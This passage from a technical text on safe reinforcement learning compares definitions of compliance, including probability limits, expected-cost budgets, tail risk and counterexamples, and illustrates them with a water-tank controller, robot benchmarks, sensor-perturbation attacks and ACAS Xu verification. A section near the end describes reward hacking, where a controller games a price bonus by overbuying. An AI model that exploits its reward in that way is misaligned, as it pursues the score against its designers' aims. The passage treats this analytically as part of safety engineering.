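P_π(the run violates φ) ≤ δ.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Lean meets this definition with δ = 0.1 but not with δ = 0.05. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the same definition for applications such as driving, where a single collision is unacceptable. They would prefer a guarantee for every run, but consider it too ambitious and settle for high probability.

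Paternain and colleagues define safety for the whole run, which is stricter than limiting the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. If a controller has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, it violates the rule in 63 per cent of its runs.

A probability limit works for any formula that a finite run can decide. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, consider a drone that has to make regular deliveries and earns its reward by monitoring valuable areas between them. They write the delivery task as a formula with deadlines, allow some slack in those deadlines, and require the formula to hold with at least a chosen probability in every training episode, including the first. Their algorithm uses the drone's position, the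 state of the formula's automaton and the time left to compute a lower bound on the probability of finishing the task. If an action could bring this bound below the chosen level, the algorithm instead chooses actions that lead towards completing the task. The method requires information about which moves are possible and which of them are sufficiently likely, but not exact transition probabilities.

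### Budgets for expected cost, and limits on the tail

The most common formulation in safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a book in 1999. It adds a cost signal c and a budget d to the usual problem:

maximise E_π[G] subject to E_π[C] ≤ d, where C = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …

The cost can be 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, or it can measure severity, for example in litres beyond the limit. Many papers also discount it. A limit on the average total accurately expresses some requirements. For example, a water company with an annual leakage allowance cares about the sum over many days, and one bad day matters only for what it adds to that sum.

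Vignola and colleagues set a budget on expected cost because this framework inherits many classical results about Markov decision processes and can express different notions of safety. The system's true dynamics are unknown, so their method searches for a policy whose expected cost stays within budget under every model that is still plausible given the data. The policy therefore has to be safe even under the worst plausible model, but only on average over the noise within each model.

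An average treats one run with a cost of 100 like a hundred runs with a cost of 1. A designer who is more worried about the extreme run can limit a tail measure, most often the conditional value at risk. For a chosen fraction q, this is the average cost of the worst q of all runs. In symbols,

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q }.

At q = 1 it equals the expected cost, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst cost with any real probability. Yinlam Chow and colleagues developed training algorithms for such constraints in a 2017 paper. Zhang and colleagues describe this line of work as aiming to restrict violations in extreme scenarios.

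### Two controllers on which the definitions disagree

Two controllers, Steady and Rare, have runs of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. Steady has exactly one unsafe step in every run, at a random time. Rare has no unsafe steps in 99 per cent of its runs, but in the other 1 per cent all 100 steps are unsafe. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run.

| Definition of compliance | Steady | Rare |
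|---|---|---|
| Every run complies | **fails** | **fails** |
| At most 5% of runs violate | **fails** (100%) | passes (1%) |
| At each step, at most a 5% chance of being unsafe | passes (1%) | passes (1%) |
| Expected cost at most 1 | passes (1) | passes (1) |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs at most 10 | passes (1) | **fails** (20) |

The value of 20 is the average cost of the worst five runs in a hundred, of which one has a cost of 100 and four have a cost of zero. The two controllers rank in opposite orders under the probability limit and the tail limit, but they have the same expected cost and step-by-step probability.

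The right ranking of the two controllers depends on the damage an unsafe step does. If an unsafe step is a collision, Steady crashes in every run and Rare is clearly better. If it is a minute without water pressure, customers may never notice under Steady, but one run in a hundred under Rare leaves them without water for well over an hour.

### Turning a probability limit into a cost

A cost budget can still guarantee a probability limit if the designer chooses the cost and the budget to suit that limit. Paternain and colleagues proved a version of this result without discounting. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends it to discounted costs and uses it to train robots.

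Suppose a run has T + 1 states, numbered from 0 to T. The designer charges 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) for each safe one. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, these are 0.999 and −0.001. Every state contributes −δ/(T+1), which adds up to −δ over the run, and every unsafe state contributes another 1. If N is the number of unsafe states, the total cost is

N − δ.

Requiring an expected total of at most zero therefore means E[N] ≤ δ. A run violates the rule exactly when N is 1 or more. The number N is at least 1 in those runs and 0 in all the others, so its average cannot be less than the share of runs that violate:

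P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ δ.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because N counts every unsafe state, while the probability limit counts each violating run once. If violating runs have m unsafe states on average, then E[N] = m × P(N ≥ 1), so the budget requires the violation probability to be at most δ/m.

For Lean, E[N] (0.079) and the violation probability (0.078) are almost equal because nearly all its violating runs have one unsafe reading. For Rare, m is 100. With δ = 0.05, Rare comfortably meets the probability limit, but its E[N] of 1 is twenty times the budget. It would meet the budget only if at most one run in 2,000 violated the specification.

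Compliance also limits the expected count of unsafe states. If at most a share δ of runs violate, and no run can have more than T + 1 unsafe states, then E[N] is at most (T + 1)δ. For 100-step runs and δ = 0.05, a controller with an expected count of 0.05 or less must comply, and one with an expected count above 5 cannot. A count between these values, such as the expected count of 1 that Steady and Rare share, is not enough to determine whether a controller complies.

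Chen and colleagues use these two bounds to work out how much reward the conversion can cost. Let P* be the best expected return under the probability limit and P̂* the best under the converted budget. Assuming that the class of policies is rich enough to represent any policy, they prove that

P̂* ≤ P* ≤ P̂* + λδT/(T+1).

The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the budget also meets the probability limit. The right inequality comes from relaxing the budget until it admits every policy that meets the probability limit. This lowers the required average share of safe states from 1 − δ/(T+1) to 1 − δ, a change of δT/(T+1). The multiplier λ measures how much return the controller gives up for each unit of that required share, so the conversion loses little return where safety is easy to achieve. The bound also shrinks with δ if λ stays the same, but λ depends on δ and may grow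 as the requirement becomes stricter.

The monitor built from the temporal-logic formulas can express the violation probability exactly as an expected cost. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 only when the monitor first enters "Broken", the total cost is 1 in a violating run and 0 in any other, so its expected value is the violation probability. But the training algorithm then receives at most one signal per run. Mestres and colleagues report that training tended to stall when they used the probability constraint directly, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They instead assigned a cost to each unsafe state, even though this is stricter than necessary.

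### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, an unsafe state at time t costs only γᵗ. The budget shrinks too, because the credits for safe states are also discounted, but late violations become cheap compared with the total. Mestres and colleagues show that a policy that meets the discounted constraint has a violation probability of at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

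The proof replaces every weight with the smallest one, γ^T, so κ grows quickly with the length of the run. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 100 states, κ is about 1.7, so a target of 10 per cent guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 17 per cent. With 500 states, κ is about 30, and the same target gives an upper bound of 3, which every controller satisfies because a probability cannot exceed 1.

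The bound is weak because a controller can meet the constraint while violating the rule in every run. In a run of 500 states with δ = 0.1, the discounted credits add up to about 0.0199, while an unsafe last state subtracts only 0.0066, so a controller that left the safe set in the last state of every run would still meet the constraint. Mestres and colleagues propose dividing the credit δ/(T+1) by κ. This restores the original guarantee, but here it would make the credit thirty times smaller and the constraint much harder to satisfy.

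### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and for a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets without hitting obstacles. The safety rule for walking required the robot to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, lean no further than a set limit, and keep its centre of pressure within the area its feet supported. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and from the edge of its arena, so some violations were only near misses. The probability target δ was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

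The method starts with an update from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. It keeps the update if estimates from recent runs suggest that the update satisfies the safety constraint. Otherwise, it uses the closest update that does. The method uses a smoothed version of the cost above, which gives a safe state less credit the closer it is to the limit. This encourages the robot to stay away from the limit, and the guarantee still holds because the smoothed cost is never lower than the original.

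In simulation, the researchers measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five training runs for each method. On all three humanoid tasks, the new method had fewer violations than plain PPO with the same task reward, though this was an easy comparison because plain PPO had no separate safety signal. On the squatting task, the new method was also safer than two established algorithms for cost budgets, and it performed the task better than one and very similarly to the other. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well when the researchers chose a suitable penalty weight. On the drone task, where plain PPO did have safety penalties, the new method kept violations low at a comparable task return. The squatting, crawling and drone controllers also worked on the real robots without further training.

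These results show that the converted cost is a useful training signal, but not that the theory guarantees the low violation rates. The experiments used γ = 0.99, with 500 decisions per humanoid episode and 1,000 per drone episode. Over a whole episode, the discounted bound on the probability of a violation is therefore about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone. Both values exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in either case. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions.

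One departure from the formula may have helped. The training program estimated the constraint from segments of 24 or 32 decisions, which could begin partway through an episode, and restarted the discounting in each segment. A violation late in an episode could therefore count as much as an early one, whereas the formula gives later violations less weight.

### Are expected-cost budgets too weak?

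Budgets became popular largely because they are easy to train with. The expected cost has the same form as the expected return, so an algorithm can estimate it by averaging over recorded runs and reduce it with the methods it already uses for reward. For this reason, Paternain and colleagues turned their probability limit into a sum. The probability of being safe at a given step is the expected value of a signal that is 1 in safe states and 0 elsewhere, so an algorithm can add it up over steps like a reward.

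This advantage has shrunk. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how the probability of a fully safe run changes with the policy's parameters, so an algorithm can train on that probability directly. Mestres and colleagues derive estimates for both kinds of constraint from one older identity. The remaining problem is the practical one of sparse signals.

The main objection to budgets in 2026 is that they do not protect individual runs. Li and colleagues point out that even the best solution to the constrained problem can include runs that violate the rule, since the constraint applies only to the average. Zhang and colleagues add that a single run can be unsafe at particular steps while its total cost stays below the threshold. Chen and colleagues had already gone further, noting that a controller can meet its budget even if every run violates the rule, as Steady does. In simulated aircraft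 experiments, Li and colleagues found that a budget-based method allowed more unsafe behaviour than their own state-wise method, while earlier state-wise methods tended to be more cautious.

Defenders of budgets can answer that the weakness lies in the size of the budget, not the form of the constraint. If the cost is never negative and the budget is zero, the expected cost stays within budget only if violations have probability zero. Zhang and colleagues rely on this themselves in one of their ways of enforcing a state-wise constraint, which requires a discounted count of unsafe steps to be zero. With a budget of δ expected unsafe steps per run and no discounting, at most a fraction δ of runs can violate the specification. Under unbounded disturbances, a stricter definition may rule out every controller.

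This answer works only for budgets derived from a probability limit. A budget of 25 unsafe steps per run does not establish how many runs are safe, and Li and colleagues note that the best budget varies between tasks, which suggests that designers often tune it. A state-wise constraint is stricter and formally allows no violations, but a program that learns its safety values from data can get them wrong, so Li and colleagues test the safety of their trained policies by experiment.

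### What counts as a counterexample

If the definition requires every run to comply, a tester needs to find only one violating run to show that the controller violates its specification. A single run of Lean with a surge in step two disproves the claim that Lean always keeps the rule, provided the surge is within the assumptions. For a state-wise constraint, the tester needs to find one unsafe state and a permitted run that leads to it.

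A single violating run does not show that a controller breaks a probability limit, because the limit allows some violations. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a counterexample as a set of violating runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.05, Lean's most probable violating runs are the four with exactly one surge, each with a probability of 0.02 × 0.98³, or about 0.0188. Two of them total 0.038, which is within the limit, but three total 0.056, so any three form a smallest possible counterexample. With δ = 0.1 there is no counterexample, because all of Lean's violating runs together have a probability of 0.078.

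Han and colleagues find such sets by treating the model as a graph in which the length of each transition is minus the logarithm of its probability. The most probable violating run is then the shortest path to a violation. A k-shortest-paths algorithm lists violating runs from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the limit.

These sets of runs can become too large to be useful. Suppose a pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each cycle, and the specification allows a failure probability of at most 0.5 over a long period. The probability that the pump fails within n cycles is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.5 at n = 69, so a counterexample needs 69 runs that differ only in when the pump fails. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) analyses this kind of growth and shows that for some violated properties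 no finite set of runs is enough. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) therefore groups similar runs into "witnesses" and reports the probability of each group. The software described in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) returns a small part of the model that is enough to break the limit, which is easier to read than a long list of runs.

If the assumptions leave some choices open without giving them probabilities, the tester has to supply those choices too. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) counts a limit as violated if at least one way of making these choices raises the probability above it. A trained controller's actions are already settled, so the open choices are usually the starting state or the behaviour of the surroundings. A counterexample could then be a starting level and a set of runs from it.

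The same reasoning applies to budgets. If costs are never negative, a set of runs shows that a controller exceeds its budget d when the sum of their costs, each multiplied by the run's probability, is more than d. To show that the controller exceeds a tail limit b on the worst fraction q of runs, the set must have a total probability of at most q and a weighted sum of more than q × b. Rare's bad runs meet this condition for the limit in the table, since 0.01 × 100 = 1 is more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

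All these sums require a model that gives each run a probability. If the disturbances are real numbers, such as wind speeds, any single run usually has a probability of zero, so the probabilities of a list of recorded runs add up to zero. The tester then has to either measure the probability of whole regions of disturbances or estimate the violation rate from random samples, though an estimate is statistical evidence and not a proof.

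## How does a violation differ from a low-reward run?

None of the definitions of compliance so far uses the reward. An engineer might still hope to use return as a rough safety check, on the theory that a controller doing something dangerous is probably also doing its job badly. The four runs of the water tank contradict this. Here they are in order of return:

| Run | Return | Safety rule | Margin |
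|---|---|---|---|
| B | −30 | **broken** | −10 |
| A | −70 | kept | 20 |
| D | −130 | **broken** | −10 |
| C | −160 | kept | 40 |

When the four runs are ranked by return, violating and compliant runs alternate, so no cut-off on return can separate them. Flagging every run with a return below −100 catches run D, but it misses the empty tank in run B and wrongly flags run C, which has the largest margin of the four. Every other cut-off that flags low returns also gets at least two runs wrong. Flagging only returns above −50 would work better, because it would catch run B and make just one mistake, missing run D.

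This happens because the tank's reward penalises only pumping. The highest possible return is therefore 0, which a controller gets by never pumping. The tank's levels are then 50, 30, 10, 0 and 0. A run that follows the rule must pump in at least 40 litres, so its return can't exceed −40.

### What the four combinations tell an engineer

Someone has to choose the line between a "good" run and a "poor" one. Suppose the water company calls a run good if pumping costs at most 100. The four runs then cover all four combinations of safety and performance.

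Run A is safe and good, so nothing needs fixing under these conditions. The engineer's next step is to test other conditions, such as the demand of 28 litres per step, which led to a violation with the same inflows.

Run C is safe but performs poorly. Buying 40 litres at the high price accounts for 120 of its total cost of 160. The engineer can look for a cheaper controller without urgency, because the only loss is money.

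Run D is unsafe and has a low return. Anyone monitoring returns would probably notice a problem, but a higher return wouldn't show that the controller had become safe. If the controller went from producing run D to producing run B, its return would rise by 100 and its margin would still be −10.

Run B is unsafe but has the highest return, which makes it the hardest case to notice. More training on the same reward is unlikely to help, because an even emptier tank would earn more reward. The engineer has to change the reward, constrain the training or put a shield between the controller and the valve.

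### Ranking and classifying

The return is a sum, so gains can offset losses. In the tank, saving three litres at the low price makes up for buying one at the high price. The safety rule joins five conditions with "and", so one bad reading violates it, no matter how good the other four are or how much the controller saves on pumping.

An engineer can therefore use return to rank two runs, but needs the specification to determine whether either is acceptable. The specification does not rank acceptable runs. Under the tank's rule, runs A and C are equally compliant, although their returns differ by 90.

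The robustness margin and the return are both numbers that rank runs, but the margin's zero point comes from the rule, while the return's depends on how the designer happened to write the reward. A margin of −10 therefore means a violation in any system and in any units.

Suppose the designer adds 50 to the reward at every step. All four returns rise by 200, so the returns of runs B, A, D and C are now 170, 130, 70 and 40. Every return is now positive, but the order is the same and the same two runs break the rule. With a discount factor γ, each return rises by 50(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) instead, which is also the same for all four runs. A return is therefore low only relative to other returns for the same task and reward.

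Such a shift is harmless only when all runs have the same length. Many simulators stop a run at the first violation. If the tank's simulator did so, the run of the controller that never pumps would end after step three with a return of 0, still the highest possible. With 50 added per step, its return would be 150. A controller that adds 20 litres in step one and nothing afterwards would last all four steps, with levels of 50, 50, 30, 10 and 0. Its return would be 180, now the highest possible because each extra step adds 50. The shift has changed which controller is best, but the new best controller also breaks the rule, one step later.

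### What an average return hides

Lean, which like Reserve faced random surges in demand, always buys the same 40 litres at the low price. Its return is therefore −40 in every run, including the 7.8 per cent of runs in which it breaks the rule, so its returns cannot show whether or how often it does so.

Reserve scores −60 without a surge. After a surge in step one, it buys 20 litres at the high price to refill the tank, and its return drops to −120. An engineer who investigated the lowest returns from both controllers would find Reserve recovering from surges as it should, and would have no reason to look at Lean.

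In many systems a violation lowers the return, but a rare violation can change the average too little to detect. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a crash that lowers that run's return by 500 points. The average return then falls by 0.5 points. If ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 50 points, chance alone typically moves an average over 1,000 runs by about 1.6 points, which is enough to hide the effect of the crash. The same difficulty arises with a simulated humanoid that rarely falls, an example discussed later with counterexample search.

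### Benchmarks with two scores

Researchers who compare methods for safe training now usually report return and safety cost separately. An influential early example is Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. OpenAI argued, as quoted by the technology news site Packt Hub, that under this approach "we pick outcomes", such as an acceptable level of cost, and leave the algorithms to work out the trade-offs.

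Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used Safety Gym tasks among others to compare ten methods that learn from recorded data. In one task, a robot earns reward for circling a point and incurs cost when it crosses a safety boundary. The researchers scaled returns so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1, and they divided costs by the permitted limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds it. These are four of the ten results:

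| Method | Return | Cost (limit = 1) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0.86 | 5.51 | **unsafe** and good |
| RCDT (the paper's own method) | 0.58 | 0.56 | safe and good |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 14.93 | **unsafe** and poor |
| BC-Safe | 0.41 | 0.16 | safe and poor |

RCDT's return is also only relatively good. It is the highest among the methods that stayed within the limit, but the three highest-return methods of the ten exceeded it. Safe and unsafe methods are mixed in the ranking by return, as the tank's runs are.

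The difference is even clearer in a task where the simulated robot HalfCheetah earns reward for running but incurs cost above a speed limit. Two methods each had a return of 0.97, but one incurred 13.1 times the cost limit and the other 0.04 times, so the safe method could not be identified from return alone.

Bai and colleagues choose a winner by excluding the methods that exceed the cost limit and then comparing the returns of the rest. *CRAX* does the same in its 24 comparisons, which cover eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The winner is the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. PPO, which was trained without regard to cost, won two of the 24. Training for reward alone can therefore produce a controller that stays within the limit, but PPO met the limit only about one time in eight across all the comparisons.

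*CRAX* also illustrates that reward may change little when safety changes. In one episode, a robot had to reach as many goals as possible. PPO reached 33 by driving straight through hazards, while a constrained method called CRPO reached 31 and went around most of them. On a circling task, PPO stayed outside the permitted arena for the whole episode.

"Safe" in these comparisons means that the average cost was within a limit, which is weaker than requiring every run to comply. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tested several methods on a task of this kind with a cost limit of 25. One method passed with an average cost of 24.9 and another failed with 26.5, though their returns were almost equal (26.8 and 26.2). The costs of single episodes had a standard deviation of about 25, so the passing method must have exceeded the limit in some episodes. Each average came from 500 episodes, so sampling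 error alone could move it by a point or two, and a test like this can't always determine whether a controller meets the specification.

The same paper's results for HalfCheetah show how an average can mislead about both scores at once:

| Method | Return (mean ± standard deviation) | Cost (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 3,321.7 ± 3,430.0 | **195.3** ± 389.3 |
| SAC-SGPC (the paper's own method) | 2,658.0 ± 161.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

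SAC-Lag had the highest average return of the seven methods and the only average cost above the limit. Its standard deviations are also unusually large. Each method produced five trained controllers, each tested for 100 episodes. If one SAC-Lag controller had a return of about 10,200 and a cost of about 976, while the other four had returns near 1,600 and costs near zero, the means and standard deviations would almost exactly match the table. Other mixtures could also fit, but this one is plausible because an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a cost of 976 would mean the robot was speeding nearly all the time. In that case, SAC-Lag's high average return would come entirely from one unsafe controller, and its four safe controllers would be mediocre runners.

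### Attacks on reward and attacks on safety

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) studied what happens when something goes wrong with a single controller, which comparisons between methods don't show. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, they made small changes to the sensor readings that trained controllers received. They chose some changes to lower the controller's reward and others to make it break its safety rule.

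One of their tasks requires a simulated robot to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Before any interference, the controller reached the goal in more than 95 per cent of runs and broke the rule in fewer than 2 per cent. With the largest changes to the readings, the results were:

| Purpose of the changes | Runs that broke the rule | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reward (three methods) | 7–11% | 84–88% |
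| Break the rule, with equally limited knowledge of the system | 39% | 50% |
| Break the rule, with full knowledge of the system | 75% | 20% |

Attacks on the reward therefore caused few violations on this task. The contrast is weaker elsewhere. For an electric motor, attacks with limited knowledge of the system caused violations in 22 per cent of runs when they targeted safety and in 16 to 21 per cent when they targeted reward. Much of the safety attacks' overall advantage came from knowing more about the system.

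The drop in completed tasks in the last column is partly a result of how episodes ended. Each episode stopped as soon as the robot either reached the goal or broke the rule, so a run that broke the rule could not go on to reach the goal. The researchers reported completion rather than return, so the figures don't establish whether reward falls along with safety, or how much reward a controller would have collected if the run had continued. In the examples they plotted, progress towards the goal, calculated from the altered readings, looked at least as good during the attack as it really was, so an operator who watched only that number would have seen no warning.

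Jiang and colleagues also tested controllers trained with a cost limit by four standard algorithms, and included an existing attack designed to *raise* the reward. On both tasks and for all four algorithms, the largest changes caused more violations when they were chosen to raise the reward than when they were chosen to lower it. With constrained policy optimization, the attack that raised the reward led to violations in 32 per cent of runs on the goal task, compared with 15 to 19 per cent for the three attacks that lowered it. A likely explanation is that the most direct route to the goal often goes through a hazard, as it did for PPO in *CRAX*.

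Low reward was a much better warning in the study's last experiment, in which a controller balanced a pole on a moving cart. The rule required the cart to stay near the centre and the pole to stay upright, and the reward was the robustness margin of that rule. With moderate changes to the readings, one of the reward attacks made every run fail, while the safety attack left 54 per cent of runs compliant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the close connection between reward and safety in the task. A falling return can be a useful warning when the controller's whole job is to stay within limits, but an engineer has to establish the connection between reward and safety for each system.

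### Aircraft networks and separately written rules

Designers outside reinforcement learning also optimise a system for one criterion and check it against another. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes measurements such as another aircraft's distance, direction and speed, and outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn.

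Its developers calculated its advice from a mathematical model of encounters instead of training it by reinforcement learning. The advice was meant to reduce the probability of a collision while minimizing unnecessary alerts. The resulting lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers developed 45 small neural networks to replace it that together need less than 3 megabytes.

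In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties that the networks' outputs should have in particular situations. These properties don't include the collision risk or the number of alerts, which the original calculation had balanced. For each property, their program searched for an input that broke it. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input it covers, barring rounding errors in the program's arithmetic. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad output between the tested points. *Reluplex* handles networks built from a simple type of unit, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

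The program found violations of two properties. One requires that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-rated advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and so may continue a turn when the other aircraft is already distant.

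The other property applies to a single network. If the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network must either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict". The program found an input for which the network did neither. The output also disagreed with the original lookup table, and the same discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, so the researchers planned to retrain the network.

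Both violations are outputs that break a rule about outputs, not collisions. Katz and colleagues leave to future work whether following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart. The seriousness of a violation also didn't depend on how many networks had it. The researchers accepted a failure in 35 networks but decided to correct one found in a single network. Whether a system violates its specification is therefore a definite fact, but someone still has to decide how much the violation matters.

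### Reward hacking is a different fault

A violation is a mismatch between a controller's behaviour and its specification. It differs from reward hacking, in which a controller collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend because the reward doesn't match their aim. Either can occur without the other, though people sometimes use "reward hacking" for any unsafe behaviour by a high-scoring controller.

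The controller that never pumps breaks the safety rule but still earns the highest possible return, because the reward leaves out the tank's purpose, which is to supply water.

A controller can hack its reward without violating the safety rule. Suppose the company wants to move its pumping to cheaper hours and adds a bonus of 2 for every litre bought at the low price. Each of those litres now earns 2 and costs 1, so the controller gains by buying as many as it can. It adds 50 litres in step one and 50 in step three, and the levels are 50, 80, 60, 90 and 70. The company wanted to buy the same amount of water at a better time, but the controller bought 30 litres more than in run A to collect the bonus. All five readings are within the limits, so the run complies, and checking the safety rule would not reveal the extra buying.

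Run D is a violation without reward hacking. The controller simply performed badly. It overfilled the tank and also paid heavily for water, so it didn't gain reward by exploiting a loophole.

Reward hacking and violations can need different repairs. A designer who finds reward hacking has to correct the reward, because better training would only make the controller more effective at the wrong task. A violation might instead come from poor training, a faulty sensor or an unexpected disturbance, and the reward may be fine. A reward can also be incomplete on purpose. *CRAX* measures danger with a separate cost signal, so PPO cuts through hazards because it ignores that signal, not because the reward is wrong.

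### What the right reward would have to do

One could object that all these examples use a bad reward, and that the unsafe runs would score badly if the tank's reward included everything the company cared about. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as the "right" reward, which can mean two things.

A designer who only wants training to produce a safe controller needs the controller with the highest expected return to comply with the rule. Under the current reward, the best possible return is 0 for a run that breaks the rule and −40 for a run that keeps it, so a suitable reward would have to reverse that order. It would not have to rank every other run correctly. Even with such a reward, training might not find a controller that complies.

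A tester who wants to use return to detect violations needs a much stronger condition, that every run that breaks the rule scores below every run that keeps it. The most wasteful compliant run in the tank adds 20, 50, 0 and 50 litres. Its levels are 50, 50, 80, 60 and 90, and its return is −320. The run that never pumps breaks the rule but now scores 0, so a reward that met the condition would have to rank it below this compliant run.

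The reward must also depend on the same information as the rule. The tank's timed rule permits a first reading of 80 but forbids a second. A reward based only on the current level would be the same for both readings, so it would also have to depend on the monitor's state.

If the specification limits the probability of a violation, the right reward also depends on that limit. Lean meets a limit of 10 per cent and is cheaper than Reserve, so the reward should rank Lean higher. Lean exceeds a limit of 5 per cent, so under that limit the reward should rank Reserve higher, even though the tank, the pump and the prices are the same.

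For a small tank with known limits, a designer can choose a reward that meets these requirements, for example by making the penalty large enough, though this may not work in general. But to choose that reward, the designer must already know which runs count as violations and how often the company will accept them. The designer therefore needs the specification before choosing the reward, even if training never uses the specification directly.

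## When is a violation the controller's fault?

In run B, the tank emptied because of the controller's choices. Run A started from the same level and faced the same demand, but the controller did not break the rule. Other violations would happen whatever the controller did. A tester who wants to improve the controller needs to tell these apart from the ones it could have prevented.

Suppose the controller receives an accurate forecast of each step's demand before it sets the valve, and the forecast for step one is 80 litres instead of the usual 20. If the controller adds 50 litres, the level drops from 50 to 20 and the run still complies. If it adds only 10, as in run B, the tank empties, but this violation is avoidable because an inflow of 40 litres or more would have prevented it. If the forecast is 100 litres, no action complies, because the tank ends the step empty even with the pump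 at its maximum.

### The states from which failure is still avoidable

Control theorists use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which some controller can still keep the rule. With demand fixed at 20 litres per step, every level from 10 to 90 is in the kernel, because a controller can hold the level steady by adding 20 litres each step.

Harsher assumptions make the kernel smaller. Suppose demand can reach 60 litres in every step, 10 more than the pump can supply. The tank may then lose 10 litres per step even with the pump at its maximum, so it must hold 10 litres for each remaining step, plus the 10 that the rule requires at the end.

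| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level that the rule permits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest level in the viability kernel | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The starting level of 50 is only just inside the kernel. If demand is 60 and the controller adds 40 litres in step one, the level falls to 30, which is well within the permitted range but outside the kernel. If demand stays at 60, the highest levels the controller can reach over the next three steps are 20, 10 and 0. The violation appears only at the last of these readings, but the decision in step one caused it.

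The kernel depends on the rule, the pump, the possible demand and the length of the run, but not on the controller under test. If the run never ended, a constant demand of 60 would eventually drain the tank from any level, and the kernel would be empty. Research on safe value functions also uses the kernel to calculate how large a penalty for failure must be, which matters for the dispute over penalties in the reward.

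### A bug as a gap between the controller and the best alternative

Many testing methods search for any behaviour of the environment that leads to a failure. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) object that the policy is not to blame for a failure that no policy could have avoided. They define a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better.

To apply the definition, a tester first chooses a testing objective, which assigns a value to each policy in each state. Let V^π(s) be the value that policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) the best value that any policy can achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

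|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

For a failure formula, the value is 1 if the run avoids the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The gap between the best possible value and the controller's value is then positive only if the controller fails and some other policy would not. With a forecast of 80 litres, the tank's starting state is a bug in a controller that adds 10 litres, because the controller's value is 0 and the best possible value is 1. With a forecast of 100 litres, the best possible value is also 0, so the state is not a bug in any controller.

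The testing objective can differ from the training objective. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of a car, whose training must account for travel time as well as safety. Nobody can expect a learned policy to be optimal on everything, but it must avoid failure, so it makes sense to test for that alone. Testing the tank controllers by their training return would perversely count the starting state as a bug in the safe controllers that produced runs A and C, but not in the controller that never pumps.

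A state can also be a bug when the controller's first action there is optimal. Suppose demand is 60 litres in every step. In step one the controller adds 50 litres, the only choice that keeps the level in the kernel, and the level falls to 40. In step two it adds nothing, and the level falls to 0. Although the mistake comes in step two, the starting state is a bug because another controller would have kept the rule from there.

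Steinmetz and colleagues reject the perhaps more natural definition that counts only the states in which the chosen action is itself wrong, because a policy could have no wrong actions under this definition and still fail. Their example has two neighbouring states, each one step from the goal. A policy that always moves from each state to the other never reaches the goal. Yet neither move is wrong in itself, since a different policy could make the same move and then step to the goal.

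### Why confirming a bug is as hard as planning

To confirm a bug in a given state, a tester must show that another policy would have done better from there, which is in general at least as hard as finding a good plan from that state. Engineers often train a policy because planning is too slow for their problem. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use test oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others.

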